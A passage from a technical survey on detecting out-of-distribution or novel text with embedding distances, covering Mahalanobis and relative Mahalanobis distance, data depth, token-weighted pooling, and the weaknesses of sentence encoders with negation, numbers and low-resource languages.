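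A barely invertible covariance matrix still gives poor scores, because the sample understates the variance in some directions and overstates it in others. Random matrix theory predicts the size of these errors. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 1,024 directions.

| Reference texts | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 2.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 1.74 |
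| 100,000 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

With 2,000 texts, sampling error alone would make the score weight one deviation 36 times as heavily as another of the same size. With 100,000 texts, the factor would be 1.5.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo et al., 2022) used 10,000 texts for a summarization model with 1,024-dimensional embeddings and 100,000 for a translation model with 512-dimensional embeddings. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) fitted Gaussians to the hidden states of single tokens in models such as BERT, and used them to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Accuracy leveled off at about 1,000 sentences, or 15,000 tokens.

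With less data, engineers can regularize the covariance by adding a small constant to the variance in every direction. If a direction has an estimated variance of 0.0001, its squared deviations get a weight of 10,000. Adding 0.01 to the variance reduces the weight to about 99. Regularizing makes the matrix invertible and prevents directions with almost no variance from dominating the score, but someone has to choose the constant, and some linear maps of the embeddings now change the score.

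### Subtracting a background distance

Even with perfect estimates, Mahalanobis distance can miss near-OOD text because its square sums deviations over so many directions. If the embeddings are Gaussian with 1,024 coordinates, the squared distance of an in-distribution text averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45. A text that is ordinary except in one direction, where it is 5 standard deviations out, has a squared distance only about 24 higher on average, which is well within the normal variation.

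*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes relative Mahalanobis distance as a remedy. It subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, which represents background data:

$$D^2_{\text{rel}}(z) = D^2_{\text{task}}(z) - D^2_{\text{background}}(z).$$

An invented example with two coordinates shows the effect. The reference set consists of film reviews. The first coordinate tracks how formal a text is, and its variance is 4 in both film reviews and general web text. The second coordinate tracks the subject, which hardly varies among film reviews. Its variance is 0.25 in film reviews and 4 in web text. For simplicity, film reviews and web text both have their mean at (0, 0), and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Text C, at (6, 0), is a very informal film review. Text D, at (0, 1.25), is about a subject other than film.

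| Text | Squared distance to film reviews | Squared distance to web text | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 36 / 4 = 9 | 36 / 4 = 9 | 0 |
| D | 1.5625 / 0.25 = 6.25 | 1.5625 / 4 = 0.39 | 5.86 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks C as more novel than D. But C is unusual only in its informality, which varies across all text and so doesn't indicate whether C is a film review. The subtraction removes informality's contribution to the score. D keeps almost all of its score because its position is ordinary for web text but rare for film reviews.

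The same cancellation removes the noise that comes from having many directions. Suppose that task and background text have the same mean and variance in 1,000 of the 1,024 directions, and that background text varies far more in the other 24. The 1,000 shared directions contribute zero to every text's relative distance. For an ordinary in-distribution text, that distance averages about 24, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text that is 5 standard deviations out deviates in one of the 24 directions, its extra 24 points stand out clearly against that variation.

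Ren and colleagues show that half the relative distance is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the text's likelihood under the background Gaussian divided by its likelihood under the task Gaussian. They read a negative score as a sign of in-distribution text and a positive one as a sign of OOD text, but because of the constant, the two likelihoods may be equal at a score other than zero. In the film example, they are equal at 2.77. C is four times as likely under the film Gaussian as under the web one, and D is 4.7 times as likely under the web Gaussian. If the two covariances were equal, the squared terms would cancel and leave a weighted sum of the coordinates, the same form that a logistic regression classifier learns.

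Subtracting the background distance can hide novel text. A garbled text at (20, 0) would have a squared distance of 100 to both Gaussians, so its relative distance would be 0, no higher than that of an average film review. Relative distance detects text that fits the background better than the task, but it can miss text that fits neither. Plain distance is the better check for such text.

### Inputs, outputs and the choice of background

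Researchers choose the background according to whether they have labels. For a classifier, they fit the background Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, as described in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022). The subtraction then removes variation that all the classes share, and requires no outside data.

A model that writes summaries has no classes, so Ren and colleagues used a broad corpus as the background. Their model was PEGASUS-large, which has about 570 million parameters and which they had fine-tuned to summarize BBC news articles. It consists of an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. They averaged the encoder's final hidden states to get an input embedding and the decoder's to get an output embedding, then fitted four Gaussians:

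| | Task Gaussian | Background Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Input | BBC articles | documents from C4, a large crawl of web text |
| Output | human-written summaries of BBC articles | the model's own summaries of C4 documents |

The output distance depends on what the model wrote, so it can reveal a problem that the input distance can't. For example, the model summarized some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Using the model's own summaries for the background removes the need for human summaries of C4 documents. The background then also includes the kinds of mistakes the model makes on unfamiliar text, which increases the contrast with good summaries. As a side effect, the output score partly measures whether a summary reads as if a person wrote it.

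Subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC of the input distance in all five summarization tests. For the translation model, using a different web corpus as the background changed the results only a little.

### Where a single Gaussian fails

A Gaussian has one peak, but embeddings often form several clusters. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) plotted encoder embeddings from translation models in two dimensions and found several clusters. The mean of such data can fall in a gap between clusters, where there are no texts.

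Mahalanobis distance can badly misjudge novelty when the reference texts form separate groups. Suppose that, in one dimension, half the reference texts lie around −3 and half around 3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. Together they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.25. A new text at 0 is 6 standard deviations away from both groups, yet its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible. A text in the middle of the right-hand group has a squared distance of 0.97, so it counts as more novel. Nearest-neighbor distance ranks the two texts correctly because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

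The per-class version solves this if the data has labels and each class forms one cluster. Without labels, an engineer can fit a mixture of several Gaussians, but each component normally needs its own covariance matrix. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* warns that estimating these extra matrices worsens the shortage of samples. With 1,024 coordinates, each matrix has about 525,000 separate entries to estimate.

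Darrin and colleagues avoid embeddings altogether. At each step of writing a translation, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One version of their score, Rainproof, measures how far these probabilities are from uniform and averages the result over all steps. It needs no reference set. Another version averages the probabilities over the whole translation and finds the most similar average among the reference texts, which amounts to a nearest-neighbor search in a different space. They tested both on small translation models and a dialogue model, using AUROC:

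| Kind of shift | Mahalanobis | Rainproof without reference set | Rainproof with reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Another domain | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Another kind of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Mahalanobis distance can still be useful when a Gaussian fits the embeddings badly. Text from another language, for example, can lie so far from every cluster that it is detected despite the poor fit. The poor fit matters more for shifts in domain.

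The filters also differed in the quality of the translations they kept. Darrin and colleagues set each threshold to discard about 20% of the in-distribution sentences, then scored the translations of the rest with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The Mahalanobis filter left the average for in-distribution sentences unchanged at 53.7, while the Rainproof filter without a reference set raised it to 56.1. In these tests, the sentences farthest from the mean were no harder to translate than others from the same source.

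### Robust covariance and data depth

Extreme reference texts can distort the Gaussian even if there is only one cluster. Suppose 99 texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and one corrupted text lies at 50. The corrupted text moves the mean to 0.5 and raises the variance to about 26, so a new text at 4 has a squared distance of about 0.5 instead of 16.

Robust estimators limit this influence. A standard one in statistics, the minimum covariance determinant, computes the mean and covariance from only the most compact subset of a given size, say 75% of the texts. It removes corrupted text well, but it can also remove valid texts that belong to a minority. If a reference set is 80% news and 20% computer code, the estimator may drop all the code, and every new program will then be scored as novel.

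*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance in response to new inputs. Across four near-OOD tests on images, this reduced the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 73.3% to 62.5%. It also improved relative Mahalanobis distance.

Data depth does without a covariance matrix. It measures how central a point is within a set of points. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, use a version based on ranks. A program draws a random direction, lines up all reference texts along it, and finds the share of them on either side of the new text. It keeps the smaller share and averages this over many directions:

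$$\text{depth}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \min\big(\text{share below } z \text{ along } u_k,\ \text{share above } z \text{ along } u_k\big).$$

A text in the middle of the reference set has a depth near 0.5, and one outside it in most directions has a depth near 0. The method works with any number of reference texts, and a corrupted text counts only once however far away it lies. But because depth depends only on ranks, moving a text farther away doesn't change its depth once it is outside the reference set in every direction.

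Data depth doesn't solve the problem of several clusters either. In the example with groups at −3 and 3, half of the reference texts lie on each side of 0, so the empty middle gets the greatest possible depth. Colombo and colleagues work with classifiers and compute depth separately for each class, which mostly avoids this. Text generation has no classes, and there Darrin and colleagues, Colombo among them, found that data depth did worse than Mahalanobis distance on shifts between closely related languages, with an AUROC of 0.57 against 0.70. On a larger translation model, data depth was slightly ahead, at 0.64 against 0.62.

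### Combining layers

The methods described so far can use the hidden states of any layer, and most researchers use the last. In a network trained for one task, the last layer may have lost distinctions that the task doesn't need but that would reveal an unfamiliar text. Earlier layers may still contain them.

Lee and colleagues compute a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and take a weighted sum, learning the weights with logistic regression. Colombo and colleagues object that this requires examples of OOD data. Lee and colleagues also shift each input slightly toward its closest class before scoring it, which is easy with pixel values but not with words, because words are discrete.

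Colombo and colleagues instead average a text's hidden states over all layers and compute a single score from the average, without needing OOD examples. Their detector combines this averaging with data depth. In about 51,000 configurations of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers, it improved on the best earlier AUROC by more than 3 points, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of data depth. They also found that a Mahalanobis detector's scores varied between checkpoints (copies of the same model saved at different points in training), so small differences between methods in a single run mean little.

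### Pooling tokens by direction

A better Gaussian can't recover the differences between tokens that mean pooling has averaged away. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, change the pooling instead. Their method, published in February 2026, starts from the sum over directions. For each direction $w_j$, it gives more weight to the tokens that point most strongly that way. With token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the pooled value is

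$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, w_j^\top x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^\top x_i)}{\sum_{l}\exp(\beta\, w_j^\top x_l)}.$$

The score sums the squared differences between $s_j$ and the same quantity pooled over the entire reference set, with a correction that depends only on the lengths of the directions. $\beta$ controls how selective the weighting is. Suppose one text's four tokens have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 along a direction, and another's have 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1. With $\beta = 1$, the pooled values are 3.79 and 1, which distinguishes the text with the single unusual token. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens get equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as coordinates, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

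AP-OOD learns its directions from in-distribution text by reducing that text's distances. Shrinking every direction vector to zero would achieve this trivially, so the objective also rewards longer vectors. Training doesn't change the language model.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated Ren and colleagues' summarization and translation set-ups with some changes. They also added a set-up using the language model Pythia-160M, with its pretraining corpus, the Pile, as the reference set. The table gives the average FPR95 over several OOD datasets.

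| Model and embeddings | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, input | 39.7% | 60.6% | 4.7% |
| Summarization, output | 41.5% | 39.0% | 16.3% |
| Translation, input | 80.5% | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| Translation, output | 84.3% | 81.1% | 70.4% |
| Pythia-160M, input | 76.1% | 89.6% | 55.8% |

The gain is large for summarization and modest elsewhere. Translation works on single sentences, so averaging may hide less. Perplexity, which uses no embedding distance, reached 59.3% on Pythia, close to AP-OOD and well ahead of Mahalanobis distance.

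Token weighting explains most of the gain in summarization. When Hofmann and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 and kept the numbers of directions the same, the average FPR95 for inputs was 58.6%, compared with 4.0% at $\beta = 0.25$ and 18.2% at $\beta = 2$. They chose $\beta$ by testing candidate values on held-out C4 text, even for the results they call unsupervised. An engineer with no OOD text would have to guess the value, while plain Mahalanobis distance has no such setting.

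AP-OOD can also train on OOD examples directly. With 10,000 C4 documents, its average FPR95 for summarization inputs fell to 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for a logistic regression classifier and 22.8% for relative Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD can use even a few OOD examples, whereas relative Mahalanobis distance needed at least 1,024 to have an invertible background covariance. These results favor learned boundaries when the available OOD examples resemble those the model will receive. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the boundary may be wrong when the examples differ.

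### Memory and compute

Mahalanobis distance needs far less memory and computation than nearest-neighbor distance because its requirements don't depend on the number of reference texts. For embeddings with 1,024 coordinates, the inverse covariance takes up about 4 MB, and scoring a text takes about a million multiplications. Hardt and Sun's index of the Pile, with embeddings of the same size, takes up 810 GB, and an exact search takes about 215 billion multiplications. Relative Mahalanobis distance needs twice as much memory and twice as many multiplications as Mahalanobis distance.

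The preparation also takes little computation, apart from embedding the texts. A program can compute the mean and covariance in one pass with running totals, discarding each embedding after use. Colombo and colleagues object that inverting the covariance matrix takes a number of operations proportional to $d^3$. At 1,024 coordinates that is about a billion operations, which a modern processor finishes in well under a second. The inversion becomes a burden only with much longer embeddings or with a separate matrix for each of many classes.

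AP-OOD takes longer to compute than Mahalanobis distance because it processes every token. On a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.5 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance and 6.6 milliseconds for AP-OOD. The PEGASUS encoder took 28 milliseconds and generating the summaries took 35 seconds, so computing either score before generation adds almost no time.

Mahalanobis distance also works well with a sample. A random 100,000 texts from a corpus of billions have nearly the same mean and covariance as the whole corpus, and the distances don't shrink as the corpus grows. But the mean and covariance don't preserve individual texts. If only one poem in a corpus is written in a particular style, an exact copy of that poem has a nearest-neighbor distance of 0 but can still have one of the largest Mahalanobis distances.

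## How the embedding model changes the distances

Nearest-neighbor distance and Mahalanobis distance are both computed from embeddings, so they can't detect a difference that the encoder leaves out. For example, under gte-base-en-v1.5, a popular encoder, the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" and 0.94 with its negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested these sentences on nine encoders. One gave a tie, and the other eight placed the headline closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, so measuring novelty by distance from the headline would rate the paraphrase as more novel than the negation.

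### What training puts close together

Most sentence encoders come from contrastive training. The developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer, and use the other texts in the same batch as non-matches. For a text $q$ with the match $d^+$, a common loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(q, d^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{d}\exp(\cos(q, d)/\tau)},$$

where the sum covers the match and all the non-matches, and $\tau$ is a small constant such as 0.05. Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.80 and two non-matches have 0.60 and 0.20. The loss is 0.018, so this batch has almost nothing left to teach the network. If the batch also contained the negation of $q$, at a cosine of 0.79, the loss would be 0.61 and training would push the negation away. But a random batch almost never contains such a text, so an encoder can reach a low loss by representing little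 more than the topic.

Cao also ran a larger test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, adding a negated copy of each pair's first sentence. For pairs rated above 0.8, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its partner than to its negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, they placed it closer to the negation 52% of the time. A negated sentence is therefore about as far from the original as a loose paraphrase is. Giving some coordinates more weight improved the results, so the embeddings contain information about negation that plain cosine similarity barely reflects.

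Encoders handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differ only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, thirteen encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on bare measurements. Two of the most downloaded encoders place "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. The best encoder ordered 75% of comparisons correctly. Reweighting the coordinates helped only slightly, so the errors come mainly from the embeddings rather than from the use of cosine. Any novelty filter built on these encoders would probably miss a change in a medical note's blood pressure reading from 120/80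 to 180/110.

Encoders tuned for search are trained on pairs of short queries and documents. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that these encoders score documents higher if they are short, repeat names, share exact words with the query or have the relevant information near the beginning. When a document combined these features but lacked the answer, the encoders ranked it above the document with the answer more than 90% of the time. A text's distance from a corpus can therefore depend on where in the text the new material appears.

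### Layers and pooling

A researcher can also take embeddings directly from a language model. But the model learned to predict the next token, and its last layer serves that purpose. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" may end in similar hidden states because "Paris" is the likely next word in both.

Layers other than the last often give better embeddings. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all the layers of three models on a standard collection of embedding tasks and reports that in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) also finds that the last layer isn't the best in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in models already trained as encoders, the best layer is usually among the last few, though not always the final one. *Contrastive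 Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (2025) suggests using a small validation set to choose the layer. For novelty, that set should contain pairs of texts whose novelty people have judged, since the layer that is best for search may not be best for novelty.

Pooling can matter as much as the layer. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 110 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of short film reviews. They then used Mahalanobis distance to separate film reviews from newsgroup posts:

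| Hidden states used | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | last | 0.905 |
| Mean of all tokens | last | 0.932 |
| Opening marker | all | 0.943 |
| Mean of all tokens | first and last | 0.987 |
| Mean of all tokens | all | 0.9999 |

Much of the gain comes from length and style. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's length from its embedding. It was right 49% of the time with the opening marker's last hidden state, and 91% with the average over all tokens and layers. Switching to the average raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.98 for telling short film reviews from long ones, but only from 0.834 to 0.838 for telling familiar news topics from new ones. The average is therefore useful for flagging any unusual input, but it adds a large source of error when the goal is to measure new content.

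No single encoder was best for every reference set. Chen and colleagues tested SimCSE, a contrastive encoder trained without labels, without fine-tuning it. Its error rate at the 95% threshold was 0% with newsgroup posts as the reference set and 63% with a set of short questions. Sentence-BERT's error rates were 4% and 19%, respectively.

### Offsets and thresholds

Embeddings from many models share a large common component, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This is one form of anisotropy, meaning that the vectors favor some directions over others. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of

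$$\frac{1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.8,$$

although they have nothing in common except the third coordinate. If every text in the collection has a 2 there, that coordinate says nothing about any of them. Subtracting it leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0. The distance between the normalized vectors rises from 0.63 to 1.41.

The size of the offset varies between encoders, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't carry over to another. Cao looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as almost entirely dissimilar. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 encoders gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. A filter that labels a text familiar when its cosine with another text is above 0.6 would label all of these sentences familiar under E5, but many of them novel under the other encoders.

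Subtracting the mean embedding before normalizing removes a shared offset. Mahalanobis distance already corrects for the mean and the variance, so anisotropy affects it much less than it affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) compares uses of words with the same meaning and finds that cosine similarity also falls as words become more common, by about 0.01 each time a word's frequency doubles, or about 0.1 for a word 1,000 times as common.

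For some models, cosine similarity is arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. For example, if two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and a user has (2, 1), the predictions are 3 and 1. Multiplying the items' first coordinates by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the items' cosine to 0.8. Under one common training objective, both sets of vectors score equally well.

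Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, and a second common objective gave a unique answer. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors have length 1 during training, as they do under the contrastive loss above. Normalizing them afterwards doesn't remove it. Contrastive encoders therefore largely avoid the ambiguity, but they can still be anisotropic, as E5 is even though it was trained on cosines. The ambiguity remains in the last hidden states of a language model. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 changes the cosines but not the predicted probabilities or Mahalanobis distances.

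### Hubs

Embeddings also produce hubs, the few texts that are nearest neighbors of very many others, and antihubs, which are nearest neighbors of none. Both become more common as the number of dimensions grows, according to *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software library for measuring the problem. A hub in the reference set makes many unrelated texts look familiar, while an antihub has practically no effect on the scores.

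The cause is easy to see from an average. If new texts have the mean embedding $\mu$ and total variance $V$, the squared distance from a reference text $x$ to a new text $q$ averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - q\rVert^2 = \lVert x - \mu\rVert^2 + V.$$

$V$ is the same for every reference text, so those near $\mu$ are closer, on average, to other texts. Suppose $V$ is 0.5, and $\lVert x - \mu\rVert^2$ is 0.5 for a typical reference text and 0.35 for a central one. The average squared distances are then 1 and 0.85, which makes the central text's typical distance about 8% shorter. That is a large difference at an intrinsic dimension of 30, where the 50th neighbor is only 14% farther away than the first.

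The "robinhood" score, defined in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), measures hubness as roughly the share of places in the nearest-neighbor lists that one would have to reassign for every text to appear equally often. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), which embeds words that musicians used for piano performances, reports a score of 0.25 for one encoder and 0.21 after a correction. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists about a dozen such corrections, many of which rescale each distance by how close the two texts are to their own neighbors. Subtracting the mean and normalizing again also reduces hubness, because it places all reference texts at nearly the same distance from $\mu$.

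### How much one vector can hold

A single vector has to summarize everything in a text, and some details get lost. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit for search. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some query must rank exactly those documents first, with cosines at least $2\gamma$ above all the others. Then the number of coordinates $d$ must satisfy

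$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

Under the theorem, an embedding needs at least 425 coordinates to retrieve every possible set of 100 documents from a million with a gap of 0.2. For sets of 1,000 it needs at least 3,296, which is more than many encoders produce. A novelty score doesn't need to retrieve every possible set, so the theorem matters less here than the experiment does.

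The experiment used 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" with two right answers each. The best encoders found barely a fifth of the right answers in their top 100 results, while BM25, an old method that scores word overlap, was close to perfect. The encoders also failed on a version with 46 profiles, for which 12 coordinates are enough if one optimizes the vectors directly, so a shortage of coordinates can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a text whose only new content is one detail among fifty may have nearly the same embedding as a text without that detail.

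Counting words isn't a safe replacement for embeddings. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set of profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a word-counting method, fell by 89%, compared with 39% for a Qwen3 encoder.

### Which encoder to use for pretraining data

Developers use embedding distances to choose varied training data, which allows a direct test of whether better encoders give more useful distances. Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, compared five kinds of embedding on the Pile:

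- The Universal Sentence Encoder, BERT and Gecko, a newer encoder tuned for search, are off-the-shelf models.
- "LM output" is the average of the last hidden states of a 200-million-parameter language model, which the researchers had trained on 200 billion random tokens from the Pile.
- "LM token" is the average of the same model's starting vectors, one fixed vector per token. It ignores word order, so "Mary gave the book to John" and "John gave the book to Mary" get the same embedding.

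They cut the corpus into sequences of 1,280 tokens and reduced every embedding to 64 coordinates. Then they grouped sequences that were all within a chosen distance of one another into about 170 million clusters, with five sequences each on average. They kept the most central sequence from each cluster, which left 200 billion tokens, about a fifth of the corpus. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection and tested it on 23 tasks, averaging the results over three training runs.

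The last column leaves out LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's final word, because its scores range from 21 to 40 and dominate the average.

| Selection by | Average of 23 tasks | Without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 51.9 | 53.3 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| BERT | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Gecko | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| LM token | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| LM output | 53.8 | 54.7 |

All five embeddings beat random choice. The small model trained on the same corpus did best, and the plain average of token vectors matched or beat most of the off-the-shelf encoders with a fraction of the compute. When LAMBADA is excluded, the three off-the-shelf encoders perform about equally, so Gecko's better training for search made no visible difference. Gaps of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

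Sam and colleagues also checked whether neighboring sequences were about equally hard to predict for the 1.7-billion-parameter model partway through its training. They divided the variance of the loss over the whole corpus by the variance within clusters. Both kinds of embedding from the small language model did much better on this measure than the off-the-shelf encoders. Sequences in the same cluster typically shared a theme but differed in content, such as two unrelated historical figures who both held government posts. This coarse similarity seems to be enough for spreading a training set over many subjects, but the result doesn't show that token averages can detect a new claim on an old subject.

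### Languages

Encoder quality also varies a great deal by language. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested encoders in more than 275 languages. They took English sentences that already had translations and made a small, controlled edit to change the meaning of each one, such as changing "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An encoder passes if it places the translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would score 0.5.

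LaBSE, an encoder from 2022 with under 600 million parameters, averaged 0.88 over the three test sets. Its developers trained it to match translations, using non-matches chosen to be difficult. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder averaged 0.80 and the 0.6-billion one 0.69, so size helped within one family but didn't make up for the difference in training. Encoders did best on negation and worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or made it more general, as from "penguin" to "bird". Scores were also about 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although the edit changed only one sentence each time.

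Encoders scored higher on languages with more training data. The rank correlation between a language's share of CC-100, a multilingual web corpus, and its average score was 0.77 on a set of 200 languages. On written varieties of Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, encoders typically scored 10% to 20% below their own averages. Scores were also lower for languages whose words the tokenizer split into more pieces.

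A novelty score can be too high or too low in a language that the encoder handles poorly. The encoder might place all Romansh text far from English, so a translation of a familiar article looks new. Or it might represent little of the content and place most Romansh texts close together, so any new one looks familiar once the reference set contains a few. The ALEE scores show where an encoder misses differences in meaning, but not which of these errors will result.

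### Whether encoders agree

Two embedding models can produce a similar broad layout of a corpus but give the same text different neighbors. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compares ten models, most of them variants of BERT, on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers. The models arranged the 26 disciplines in much the same way, with an average agreement of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities. But two models shared only about eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper within its discipline and period, and about four when the search covered 400,000 papers from all disciplines. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) also finds low overlap in top-10 search results, with the most overlap between models from the same family.

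These figures probably overstate how much the models disagree about novelty. If a hundred papers on a subject are about equally close, two models can list different ones as nearest and still assign similar distances. Disagreement about spread is more worrying because spread is calculated from the distances themselves. Treny Ortega compared how widely papers are spread in different disciplines. For 81% of the pairs of disciplines, at least two models disagreed about which had the wider spread, and the disagreement persisted when the sample of papers changed. Many of the differences in spread were tiny, and only 6% of the pairs remained in dispute when a difference had to exceed 10% to count. Subtracting the mean embedding reduced the 81% to 46%, so much of the disagreement came from the offset.

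Embedding models agree much better on averages over many texts. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) ranks 35 language models partly by the originality of their answers, and the overall ranking was almost identical under three small encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports that three encoders agreed closely, over 60 experimental conditions, on how far responses depart from a reference model's. Plain BERT is the exception, as its novelty ranking of language models in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) didn't correlate significantly with the rankings from three other kinds of embedding, probably because its vectors are so anisotropic.

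Averaging explains this pattern. If half the variance in each encoder's scores were error specific to that encoder, two encoders' scores for single texts would correlate at only 0.5. Averaging over 1,000 texts shrinks the error by a factor of about 32, so the two encoders can still rank models the same way. A claim that one model writes more original text than another can therefore hold across encoders even if a claim that a particular text is original doesn't.

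### Testing a novelty finding

A few checks show how much of a finding depends on the encoder:

1. Convert each encoder's distances to percentiles, using held-out texts from the reference set. "Farther out than 98% of familiar texts" means the same under any encoder, while a cosine of 0.6 doesn't.
2. Repeat the measurement with encoders from different families and, if possible, a small language model trained on the reference corpus. Compare the rankings of single texts as well as the averages, and vary the sample of texts too.
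3. Make sure that every encoder reads the same passage. In Treny Ortega's study, one popular encoder cut off half of the papers at its limit of 256 tokens. Using titles alone changed about 70% of a paper's neighbors, as much as switching models did.
4. Subtract the mean embedding and run the comparison again. Count how often each reference text appears as a nearest neighbor, and see whether the result holds without the hubs.
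5. Compare the most novel texts with their neighbors by a method that doesn't rely on one vector per text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) searches the entire pretraining corpus of the SmolLM models with ordinary embeddings, then rescores the candidates with ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for each token and matches tokens individually. BM25 can catch copied names and numbers.
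6. Plant texts with a known answer. Take a few hundred reference texts and make a paraphrase, a translation, a negated copy and a copy with different numbers of each. If the finding is about new claims, the paraphrases and translations should score as familiar and the altered copies as novel. Encoders can agree perfectly and all fail this test, because most of them learned from similar pairs.

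## How well distance detects text from another source

Most tests of embedding distance use two datasets. Researchers take one as the reference set, mix its held-out texts with texts from the other, and check whether those from the other dataset lie farther from the reference set. Distance often separates the two groups almost perfectly. It does much worse when the new texts come from the same dataset and differ only in subject.

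### New datasets and new classes

Uppaal and colleagues ran both kinds of test on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with about 0.1 billion parameters. They used the pretrained model without fine-tuning and took the opening marker's hidden state as the embedding. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, the FPR95 was 0% for six of seven other datasets, including image captions, requests to a voice assistant and HuffPost news. For the seventh, IMDB film reviews, it was 1.9% with nearest-neighbor distance and 1.2% with Mahalanobis distance.

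The researchers then split the HuffPost collection by class, using half as the reference set and the other half as OOD text. They kept similar classes, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", on the same side of the split. The FPR95 rose to 85% with nearest-neighbor distance and 94% with Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC before and after they fine-tuned the model to classify the reference texts. SST-2 is a set of short film reviews, and RTE is a set of sentences for testing logical inference.

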